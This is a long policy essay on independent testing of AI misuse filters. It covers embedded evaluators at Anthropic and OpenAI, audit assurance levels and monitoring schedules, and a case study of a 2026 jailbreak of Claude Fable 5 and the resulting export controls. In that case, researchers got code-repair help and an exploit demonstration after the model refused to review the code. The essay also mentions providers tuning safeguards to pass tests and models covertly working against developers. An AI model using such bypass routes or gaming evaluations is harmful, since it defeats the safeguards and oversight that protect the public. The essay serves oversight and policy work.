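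The best argument for having outsiders measure safeguards is that weak safeguards can harm people who never chose a provider. Suppose five providers sell equally capable models. An attacker has a 1 percent chance of getting usable malware from each of four, and a 60 percent chance from the fifth. An attacker who tries all five succeeds about 62 percent of the time. Halving the failure rates of the four careful providers would reduce the attacker's chance of success only to about 61 percent. Bringing the fifth provider down to 1 percent would reduce it to about 5 percent. A voluntary scheme would probably miss the fifth provider, whose safeguards matter most. Because attackers can also use open-weight models, the argument applies only to tasks that only hosted models can do.

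### The objections

Testers who break a filter have a working attack, and an organization that holds such attacks for every major model is an obvious target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models in March and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its public systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it considers both incidents near-misses.

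Testers can reduce this risk. METR (2026) gives each unreleased model a codename and keeps a separate copy of its code for each evaluation, which only the people working on that evaluation can open. Codenames help protect a company's release plans, but they do less to protect a jailbreak, because a thief can use it without knowing the model's codename. It would be safer to keep working attacks on the provider's premises and deposit a sealed copy with a regulator, so that the provider can't get rid of the evidence.

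Published rankings could also direct criminals to the weakest provider. But the test described earlier put the cost of finding a first cyberattack jailbreak for Grok at about $200, so a determined criminal can find weak providers without rankings, while buyers mostly can't. Giving providers a few weeks to make repairs before publication would deal with most of the remaining risk.

Cost is a weaker objection. METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about 1,100 hours, or $220,000 at $200 an hour. A large provider could easily afford this. A small one might struggle, so a scheme could charge providers in proportion to revenue.

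The shortage of skilled testers is harder to fix with money. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluating AI from inside companies. Spread evenly, the combined $2 billion would pay for about 1,000 full-time testers at $200 an hour. Probably fewer people than that can break a strong filter today, and the Forum says that few organizations can do rigorous and secure assessments. Skilled testers should therefore concentrate on attacks that adapt to a model's responses and leave routine checks to software.

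Providers may also tune their safeguards to the test. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that discussion of auditing is ahead of the science, because it's hard to tell whether a company's training has taught its models to game the benchmarks. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity about the danger of losing control of AI. The problem is easier to manage with misuse filters. A tester can write new ransomware requests every month and know that the filter should block them, whereas nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model would try to seize control. The tester could then compare results on old and new requests, much as SecureBio does with its private tasks, and publish the difference.

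The most serious objection is that outside measurement could give false reassurance. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR isn't one, because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

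Gyges is right about authority, but testers don't need it to measure a filter, only access, competence and the right to publish an unwelcome result. The danger is that customers will mistake independent evaluators' involvement for their approval. A report can reduce that danger by stating its scope, its expiry date and what the provider refused to show.

Together, these objections justify limiting what outside testers hold and publish, but not leaving the testing to providers. Providers' own tests can also leak, go out of date or make the product look safer than it is, and no outsider would be there to notice.

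### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

#### METR at Anthropic

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access comparable to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic can't veto what the team's six members publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

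METR relies on donations and refuses money from AI companies, including Anthropic, and from their employees, though it uses large amounts of free computing credit from the companies. Its donors include the UK AI Security Institute, so the British government already helps fund private evaluators as well as its own.

The lack of a veto is an improvement. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms that let Anthropic block the whole review. Anthropic didn't block or redact anything, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But a veto should affect how readers treat even a frank report, because if a company suppressed every unfavorable review, the public would see only favorable ones, however honest each reviewer had been.

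Deeper access hasn't led to fuller publication. METR's evaluators saw extensive internal data for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. METR could disclose that there were redactions and list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. When a committee of the British Parliament later asked about the redactions, White replied for Anthropic on December 4, in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), that the company couldn't provide the missing material, even to the committee, and conceded that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

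Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. That reason is much weaker for a misuse filter. A competitor learns little about training a better model from knowing that a filter missed 12 percent of ransomware requests. The successful prompts would be dangerous to publish, but a tester can publish the miss rate without them.

It's less clear whether METR will look at misuse filters. In the September essay that promised this access, which Gyges quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave embedded evaluators the job of verifying safety practices and reporting incidents. That is broad enough to include checking how Anthropic monitors its customers. But METR mainly studies whether developers could lose control of their models, and its two autumn reviews of Anthropic's risk report dealt with misalignment and automated research. Accenture's work explicitly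 includes testing safeguards, but Accenture also earns money by helping businesses deploy AI. Anthropic admits that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

#### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's description of the scope as "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use". That scope does not cover a customer who buys API access and asks for a control server.

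| Assessor | What it will examine | Published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in models | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire, which analyzes models' internal workings | Training runs, to help find and fix problems | Mostly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings made public |
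| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), and probably its monitoring | METR sets priorities within the agreed run and access |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | How well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception and similar behavior | Six weeks; no payment; nothing published about internal-only models |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outsiders "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive, and the assessors' accounts support this. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve each Transluce staff member and decides whether to grant requests for more access. It may also ask Transluce to redact non-public information,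 although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete report. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions.

OpenAI can also affect when assessors publish their findings. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. This delay should have a fixed end, as with jailbreaks that the public reports.

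Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. This term would matter a great deal if OpenAI applied it to misuse. Suppose an employee told an assessor that ransomware flags often wait 17 days for review. To publish that, the assessor would need OpenAI's confirmation or the logs. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, the assessor could report the refusal, but readers would learn only that something was missing. Apollo may publicly explain such limits, a right it regards as essential (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026).

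### Four ways to organize the work

A government institute, an embedded evaluator, a licensed auditor and a public tester would each see different parts of a provider's safeguards. No country yet licenses auditors specifically to test misuse filters, so the table describes how a licensing scheme would probably work.

| | Government institute | Evaluator inside the company | Licensed private auditor | Public test |
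|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tester? | The institute and provider agree on a test | The provider | The provider, from a list, or the licensing body | The tester |
| Who pays? | Taxpayers | Donors, the provider or the evaluator | The provider, directly or through a shared fund | Donors or the tester's customers |
| Access | Often before release; sometimes with filters off | Internal models and records; logs if the agreement allows | Whatever the law or contract requires | The ordinary API |
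| Who may edit or delay the report? | The institute, subject to its agreement with the provider | The provider can usually redact and ask for time | The provider can correct errors; a regulator could settle disputes | The tester, usually after warning the provider |
| Who checks the tester? | Ministers, legislators and public auditors | Mostly nobody outside the company | The licensing body | Anyone who can repeat the test |

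#### Government institutes

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute both test models under voluntary arrangements with companies. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had worked with both, and that outside assessors had received early and near-final versions of its o3 model. That year, Anthropic gave both institutes versions of its models without safeguards, along with scores from its classifiers.

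Institutes are the natural choice for tests that involve classified knowledge, for example about nuclear weapons. They don't depend on providers for money, though they do need them to grant access. Their findings don't always help buyers. The UK institute, for example, compared two models' safeguards without naming either model. A provider may also hesitate to show a weakness to a government that might restrict its model, as the US government did with Fable 5.

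#### Evaluators inside companies

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model miss dangers that appear earlier in development, including those behind the Hugging Face attack, and that many risks depend on the procedures around a model as much as on the model itself. This is convincing for accidents inside a laboratory. But attackers who misuse a model as customers use the finished product, so an outsider can test the part that matters most without working inside the company.

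An embedded evaluator's main advantage in studying misuse is access to logs. No other outsider can find out how long a flag waited for review, or whether a banned customer came back under another name. Unfortunately, none of the four OpenAI agreements appears to cover those logs.

Anthropic's comparison with banking also has limits. Bank supervisors work inside banks too, but they have legal powers, and a bank can't end their supervision because it dislikes a finding. Anthropic could end its agreement with METR, although doing so after a critical report would attract attention.

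#### Licensed auditors

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that private auditors check companies' safety claims using non-public information. Misuse is one of four kinds of risk they want audits to cover. They would require auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also propose standard contract terms to make it harder for companies to seek out a lenient auditor.

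The paper's model for overseeing AI auditors is the body that oversees company auditors in the United States, which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal. A similar nonprofit for AI, with standards approved by the government, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Auditors have a reason to be lenient when their clients pay them, so the paper also calls for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. Several of its coauthors work at organizations that assess AI, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain from a requirement to hire auditors. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but legislators should also hear from people who wouldn't do the audits.

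#### Public tests

Ordinary customers can test a filter without the provider's help, as FAR.AI and Gray Swan have done. The provider can't edit the results, and others can repeat a well-documented test. But these customers can't switch off the filters or read the logs, and the provider may ban their accounts.

Public testers aren't always independent in other respects. FAR.AI tests models for several providers before release, and SecureBio publishes comparisons while also working as an evaluator for Anthropic. They should disclose this work beside any ranking. They also need rules for handling what they find. Transluce treats universal jailbreaks like security flaws under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* and warns developers before the public. The AI Evaluator Forum's industry standard, AEF-1, requires evaluators to have such a policy.

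METR's experience suggests that testers rarely manage without developers' cooperation. Of the 15 evaluation reports listed on METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, 12 had company involvement, including every report on an American model. The other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek or Qwen.

For misuse filters, public tests combined with licensed auditors seem the best starting point. Public tests can cover providers that refuse to cooperate, and auditors with legal access can examine the logs. Government institutes could then focus on weapons and other subjects that private testers can't safely handle.

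### What a tester could say about a filter

The Frontier Model Forum divides third-party assessments by purpose. Suppose a provider reports that its filter blocks 95 percent of a set of 200 ransomware requests. In a confirmation assessment, an outsider checks that claim by repeating the test, judging whether the requests resemble real attacks, or reviewing the provider's reasons for treating 95 percent as enough. In a robustness assessment, the outsider uses different methods, including new attacks. The filter might block 190 of the original 200 requests but only 120 of the outsider's 200. Both results would be correct, but the second would be more relevant to whether the filter can stop a criminal.

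In the Forum's other category, supplementation, outsiders lend a provider expertise or extra staff. This can improve a filter, but it isn't independent measurement because the provider directs the work. Goodfire's role at OpenAI looks closest to this category, and Mowshowitz compares it to contract work.

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which classify audits by how much confidence they justify. At higher levels, auditors rely less on what the company tells them and examine the whole organization, whereas lower-level audits mostly describe one system. The statements below apply the levels to a hypothetical filter.

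| Level | Status | What an auditor might say |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best current practice; recommended as a baseline for advanced AI | "The version we received blocked 95% of our requests on October 1. The provider told us that customers use the same version." |
| AAL-2 | A near-term goal for the leading companies | "We also checked internal records and interviewed staff. They support the provider's account of where the filter runs and how reviewers handle its flags." |
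| AAL-3 | Not yet feasible | "We verified for ourselves that the filter covered the provider's main products throughout the quarter, with little reliance on its own account." |
| AAL-4 | Not yet feasible | "We can rule out that the provider deceived us in any way that would materially change this result." |

An audit's level describes how much confidence its findings deserve, so an AAL-4 audit could establish with great confidence that a filter blocks only 60 percent of attacks. Lower-level tests can still be useful. If an ordinary customer account produces ransomware, that is enough to show that the safeguards failed that day. Deep access matters most for checking favorable claims, since a provider might have shown the auditor a better filter than the one its customers use.

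### One provider over a year

A workable arrangement for one large provider might combine these methods, as in this invented example. Providers pay into a fund in proportion to their revenue, and a licensing body picks the tester at random from a list of accredited firms. The provider can object to a tester with a conflict of interest but can't choose the replacement.

Five testers spend four weeks on a new model before its release. They attack it with the filters on and off, and send ordinary programming and security requests to measure false positives. They then repeat the most successful attacks on the final version, since the safeguards may have changed. OpenAI has given outside teams early versions of its models since GPT-4, so early access requires little change in practice.

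After release, the firm tests the product through accounts that look like any other customer's, some bought directly and some through a reseller. It gives the licensing body a sealed list of these accounts beforehand, so that a real attacker can't claim to have been a tester. If the provider bans one of the accounts, the firm records how long that took.

Four times a year, on random dates, experts attack the product in depth. If the provider weakened its filter for 30 days, these tests would have only about a 29 percent chance of catching it. The firm therefore also runs an automated check on a random day each week, so any 30-day lapse would include at least three checks.

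Each weekly check uses 400 new harmful requests. A filter that blocks 95 percent should miss about 20 of them, and one that has dropped to 90 percent should miss about 40. Suppose the firm investigates whenever the filter misses 30 or more. If the requests are independent, each weekly check has about a 96 percent chance of catching a drop to 90 percent, and the firm will have roughly one false alarm a year. The requests must be new because a provider that stores traffic for 30 days can read last week's test.

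When the provider discovers serious misuse, the firm gets access to the relevant logs within three days. It works on the provider's premises, sees customers' names only where it needs them, and checks when the first harmful request arrived, when a filter flagged it and when a person reviewed it. It also examines a random sample of flags from weeks when the provider found no serious misuse, because otherwise it would see only the cases the provider had decided were serious.

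| | Public summary | Confidential annex |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Share of harmful requests answered and harmless ones blocked; expert hours to the first universal jailbreak | Working prompts, dangerous answers and results with filters off |
| Retests | Dates, products, results and alarms | Requests and test accounts |
| Misuse cases | Number examined, and the delays before the first flag and first review | Log extracts and identities |
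| Limits | Subjects not tested, access refused and redactions | The redacted passages |

The annex goes to the regulator and the provider's board. METR used a similar division for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, writing a private report for each company before a public one. The companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose, whereas here the regulator would decide. The public summary would expire when the provider replaced the model or substantially changed a filter, in line with Brundage and colleagues' proposal that findings should lapse once their assumptions no longer hold.

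The licensing body has to check the firm too. Once a year, the provider could secretly switch off one part of the filter on the test accounts, under the body's supervision. If the firm then reported nothing unusual, it would have to explain why it missed the change. A second firm could also repeat one of the quarterly tests without seeing the first firm's results.

At $200 an hour, the 800 hours of testing before release would cost $160,000. Four retests of 200 hours each would together cost another $160,000. With $120,000 for misuse cases and $160,000 for computing and for experts to check the answers, the total is $600,000. For a provider with $20 billion in annual turnover, that is 0.003 percent.

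### What remains in dispute

Companies and their critics disagree most about redactions. A company has good reasons to hide a working jailbreak and some reason to hide trade secrets, but it can use the same power to hide an embarrassing delay. Apollo's terms bar OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. That is a sensible rule, but the public has to trust Apollo and OpenAI to apply it. A regulator could rule on disputed passages, but this would give the government more sensitive material.

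It's also unsettled who should pay for the testing. Donations have kept METR free of company money, but they may not be enough to pay for regular tests of every large provider. If providers paid auditors directly, the auditing industry would grow faster, but auditors would have a reason to please their clients. A shared fund would avoid much of that pressure, but someone would have to make providers contribute.

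Giving auditors access to logs conflicts with the privacy promises providers make to honest customers. A law firm that paid for zero data retention wouldn't want an auditor reading its prompts, and where a provider keeps no logs there may be nothing to read. Auditors could limit themselves to flagged traffic, but then they couldn't measure what the monitoring missed. Testing the monitoring with planted attacks solves part of this problem without exposing real customers' data.

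Even supporters of outside testing disagree about what should follow a bad result. A regulator could block the release, require repairs by a deadline, or publish the result and let buyers and insurers respond. Blocking gives the test real consequences, but it relies heavily on the tester's judgment while assessors still lack common standards. Publication is easier to introduce and to correct after a mistake, though a provider with few competitors could ignore it.

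Legislators would also have to decide who is liable when a tester misses something. Brundage and colleagues want limited legal protection for auditors who follow established good practice. Protection that is too broad would leave nobody accountable for a careless test, but if it's too narrow, the few capable firms may refuse to test the riskiest models.

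## What to do when a safeguard fails

In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department responded to a reported jailbreak by barring foreigners from using the model, one of the harshest remedies available. Anthropic shut the model off for everyone for almost three weeks. Both sides have described the dispute in unusual detail, which makes it a useful case for studying how regulators should respond when a safeguard fails.

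### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, together with Mythos 5. The company had warned since April that its Mythos models were too good at finding software flaws to distribute widely, so the case for selling Fable to the public depended on its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organizations helped test those safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch.

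Within days, researchers at Amazon found a way around one of the restrictions. Anthropic shared their paper with Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and helped write the international standards for disclosing software flaws. Her account for the company, *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, explains that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. In one case, the model produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. The paper reported no new flaws in real software.

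Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then met White House officials and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. On the afternoon of June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He required a license before any foreign person, anywhere, could use either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), he gave no reason but cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones, so it shut off both models that evening.

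The government reversed itself in two steps. On June 26, it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies, while Fable stayed off (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable, but officials knew who would be using it. On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned on July 1 with a new classifier.

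### What each side says happened

A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The official said the company hadn't taken a request for a fix seriously enough. Other sources said the government had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the June 2 executive order on advanced models. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company never refused to fix anything, and that the first call gave no details, only a request to take Fable down within 90 minutes. The sources on both sides are anonymous, and they disagree even about whether Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was away at a wellness retreat.

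Administration officials said Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos. Anthropic said the reported technique exposed nothing unique to Mythos. In Anthropic's tests, weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration exploit.

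Moussouris goes further and denies that the researchers bypassed anything, on the grounds that defenders find, fix and test flaws every day. Dozens of security specialists signed an open letter against the controls, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Their letter is weaker evidence about this bypass, since Moussouris says her colleagues hadn't read the paper. Much of the other evidence comes through Anthropic, which ran the comparison with other models and chose to show Moussouris the paper.

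Still, the public evidence supports Anthropic's view of how serious the bypass was. The officials' best argument is that they couldn't wait for proof of harm. If American researchers could get around the safeguards within days, foreign intelligence services might too, and a small bypass might lead to a larger one. Anthropic had also said that the underlying model was dangerous. This argument would justify urgent tests of variations on the technique, and perhaps a short pause while testers ran them. It is a much weaker justification for an order with no stated reason, no end date and no test that Anthropic could pass to get the model back.

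### The evidence for lifting the ban

Anthropic says its new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. The company hasn't published how many attempts it made, which variations it tried or who judged the answers. By the rule of three, even if the classifier blocked every attempt, the test would need about 300 independent attempts to support that figure.

If each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of getting through, an attacker has an even chance of at least one success in 69 tries. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* gives the block rate as 99.9 percent, which would raise the number of tries to 693, but in its own post Anthropic says only "over 99%". Anthropic adds that what gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The block rate covers only one technique, so it doesn't show how well the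 classifier would block others.

As further evidence, Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". NIST, which houses CAISI, lists no report on Fable 5's safeguards among the center's news items as of early December 2026, so CAISI appears not to have published its own version of this statement or the method behind it. Readers can't tell how many attacks the researchers tried, how long they spent, or whether they used AI agents that could run code.

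CAISI has left publication to companies before. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation*, about their work together in 2025, refers readers to the companies' own posts for the resulting security improvements. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. If so, the halt either ended by July 8, the date of CAISI's next assessment, or didn't cover Chinese models.

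That assessment, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), shows what a published test of Fable could have looked like. CAISI sent 30 plainly malicious hacking requests to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, first without a jailbreak and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on it, and measured how much useful detail the answers contained. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests. It refused none of ten further tasks in which an agent had to develop an exploit step by step, without any openly malicious purpose. CAISI also ran safeguard tests on Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 for comparison, so it can evidently publish results for American models.

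The ten agent tasks are closer to the Amazon researchers' method, because neither involved an openly malicious request. A test made up only of the 30 malicious requests could have given Fable's safeguards an excellent score and missed the bypass. An outsider can't tell what "extraordinarily strong" means without knowing which kind of test CAISI ran on Fable.

The UK AI Security Institute's results were more mixed. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that within a few hours of testing the launch version, the Institute found a jailbreak for single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two days, it had extended the jailbreak to multi-step malicious actions, but it didn't get the model to complete a long attack. The Institute warned that the testing window was short and that these times don't measure how robust Fable is relative to other models.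 The British and American findings can both be right, since strong safeguards can still fail against experts.

Even if CAISI's reported verdict is accurate, it doesn't explain why the ban ended, because it applied to the old safeguards as well as the new ones. On that evidence, the original model was already well protected. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks", and pointed to CAISI when asked who had done the analysis (S&P Global, 2026). Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Fable days before it went offline, but that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision. Both accounts could be true if senior officials had an assessment and gave it little weight.

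### What the fix cost

Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic's published categories list debugging and secure coding as benign, so these blocks are false positives. The company hasn't said how many more harmless requests the classifier flags.

Suppose programmers send Fable 10 million coding requests a day and the new classifier wrongly blocks an extra 0.5 percent of them, or 50,000 a day. If each costs the user $4 in lost time, as in the earlier example of a stricter filter, the total is $73 million a year. The fix would be worthwhile only if it prevented more than $73 million a year in harm that attackers couldn't have caused with another model. If Anthropic's comparison is right, this technique added little or no such harm.

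The fix also does less than you would expect from the 99 percent figure. In Anthropic's own apps, a blocked request goes to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same flaws and write the same exploit demonstration. An attacker who triggers the classifier may get much the same answer from the older model, unless that model's own safeguards stop it. Blocking could affect customers who use the API directly more than app users. When Fable launched, a blocked API request produced no answer unless the customer had switched on the fallback, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

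Defenders bear much of this burden. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris points out that most organizations will never qualify for Mythos, so they must use a weaker model whenever Fable blocks their work. She also expects other American companies to block too much to avoid export controls of their own. A 2013 international agreement on controlling "intrusion software" caused a similar problem. Its wording was so broad that it covered information that defenders share during an attack, and she spent years helping to negotiate exemptions. Her forecast is plausible but hard to test, because providers rarely publish their false-positive rates.

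### Perfect robustness or a threshold

Officials never said publicly how robust Fable had to be. One told Axios that Fable should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, a condition unrelated to fixing the model. Willison reports in *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”* that another Axios source suggested Anthropic might only need to change its attitude. Anthropic understood the order to require a model that nobody could jailbreak, and replied that such a standard would essentially halt all new releases.

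Simple arithmetic supports Anthropic on this point. Suppose a filter lets through only one attack in a million, and attackers make 10,000 attempts a day. The first success would come after about 100 days on average, and the chance of at least one within a year would be about 97 percent. A rule that removed a model after any bypass would almost certainly remove the model this filter protects. It would also remove a model whose filter let through one attack in 100, but sooner. Neither provider could keep its model on sale by improving the filter, so the rule would give them little reason to try.

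A regulator might still accept that outcome if a single success could kill thousands of people. It should then say openly that the capability is too dangerous to sell behind any filter available today, and apply the same rule to every equally capable model. Export controls on one company's products don't do this. The open letter's signatories noted that the controls did not cover OpenAI's comparable security tools.

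For less extreme dangers, a threshold makes more sense, but the result can depend on how it is worded. Suppose experts must not be able to get harmful help from the model within 40 hours. On the UK Institute's results, Fable would probably fail if one harmful answer counted, but it would pass if the experts had to get the model to complete a long attack. A rule for agents should probably require withdrawal if the model completes a long attack and treat a single harmful answer as a warning, so that the regulator doesn't respond equally seriously to both.

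### One bypass or overall uplift

The regulator also has to decide whether to judge the bypass by itself or by its uplift, meaning what it adds to an attacker's abilities. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is an argument about uplift. Under the severity scale Anthropic later drafted, a bypass that provides no uplift gets the lowest grade, even if the bypass is embarrassing.

Looking only at the reported example, however, doesn't show whether the technique could make Fable find flaws that no weaker model could, which was the worry. The Amazon researchers used known and planted flaws, which weaker models could also find. A better test would try the technique on harder code and compare Fable's results with those of other models. Anthropic says the technique didn't expose an ability to find flaws that weaker models couldn't, but it hasn't published tests on harder code.

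CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) proposes a process that would cover this gap. CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variations, and test it on other companies' models before deciding how to respond. They would also grade its depth, meaning whether it works for one question, a long conversation, or an agent on an extended task. Grading depth would have helped here, because it distinguishes the repair work in the Amazon report from an agent that attacks a network by itself. NIST has since drafted guidance on measuring uplift from AI, and the draft is open for public comment until February 22, 2027.

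### Choosing a remedy

A regulator can require a provider to give notice of the problem, fix it by a deadline, restrict who may use the model, or withdraw the model. It can also fine the provider. The right choice depends on how easily the safeguards fail and how much harm the failure makes possible. The table applies each remedy to Fable and to a model that fails a cheap public test, such as Grok 4.5. FAR.AI estimated in July that a first cyberattack jailbreak of Grok 4.5 would cost about $206.

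| Remedy | Fable 5 in June 2026 | A model that fails a cheap public test |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Yes, with the full report, to Anthropic and CAISI | Yes, and a public warning once the provider has had time to respond |
| Repair by a deadline | Only if variations add real uplift, and with a limit on false positives | Yes, followed by a retest with new attacks |
| Restricted access | Only if tests show Mythos-level help getting through | Yes, for dangerous tasks, if the provider misses the deadline or the uplift is large |
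| Fine | No, unless Anthropic had broken a published rule or misled anyone | Yes, for missing the deadline or overstating the safeguards |
| Withdrawal | No, on the public evidence | Only if the uplift is severe and narrower restrictions fail |

Anthropic trained its new classifier in less than three weeks. If the government had ordered a repair within 21 days and left Fable running, customers would have kept access to it, and attackers would have had those weeks to use a technique that seems to offer them nothing new. The same 21 days would be riskier for a model like Grok, because FAR.AI's jailbreaks worked on most of the hacking requests it tried. The regulator could reasonably set a shorter deadline and require the provider to limit the riskiest requests to verified users in the meantime.

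Any repair order needs both a target for blocked attacks and a limit on false positives. For example, the regulator might require the filter to stop 99 percent of new variations of an attack while wrongly blocking no more than an extra 0.1 percent of ordinary coding requests.

Restricting access by nationality was a poor way to keep attackers out. The June order barred allied countries' defenders and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but not American criminals. CNAS instead suggests limiting access to people whose identity the provider has verified. Approved defenders regained access to Mythos on June 26, which was closer to that approach.

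A fine works best when delaying a repair costs the provider more than making it. If a better filter costs $2 million and the fine is $100,000 for each day after the deadline, a provider that is more than 20 days late will pay more in fines than the filter would have cost. Fining a provider just because somebody found a jailbreak would discourage it from looking for jailbreaks itself.

Failing a cheap test isn't enough to justify withdrawal either. FAR.AI's price shows how easily an attacker can get past Grok's safeguards, but it doesn't show how much the answers would help the attacker. The regulator would first have to test Grok with its safeguards off and compare it with open-weight models. If those models are just as useful for ransomware, attackers would mostly switch to them after Grok was withdrawn. If Grok is much more useful, the case for withdrawal would be far stronger than it was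 for Fable.

### What Anthropic promised, and what happened to later models

Before lifting the controls, Lutnick obtained commitments from Anthropic to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or the company breaks its commitments.

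Anthropic said it would give selected government partners early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with the models' safeguards, and assign technical staff to help test them. It would also tell the government about significant jailbreaks, provide new safeguards for testing, and share its threat reports before publication. It promised teams and computing power for joint research and said it would work toward a voluntary industry-wide standard.

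These promises should help the government learn about the next bypass sooner. They don't specify how strong a safeguard has to be, how long Anthropic has to repair it or what evidence would bring the controls back. If controls can be reimposed whenever "circumstances change", a company can't easily plan for that and might block too much.

OpenAI's next model received similar treatment without a formal order. In late June, at the administration's request, the company delayed the public launch of GPT-5.6 and limited access to partners approved by the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the process wasn't quite what the company considered optimal. The administration later approved a wider release, but it hasn't published a test or threshold that would explain either decision.

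The June 2 executive order set no public rule for these cases. It states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing, as Mondaq notes, and asks developers to voluntarily share their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. But Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow that process.

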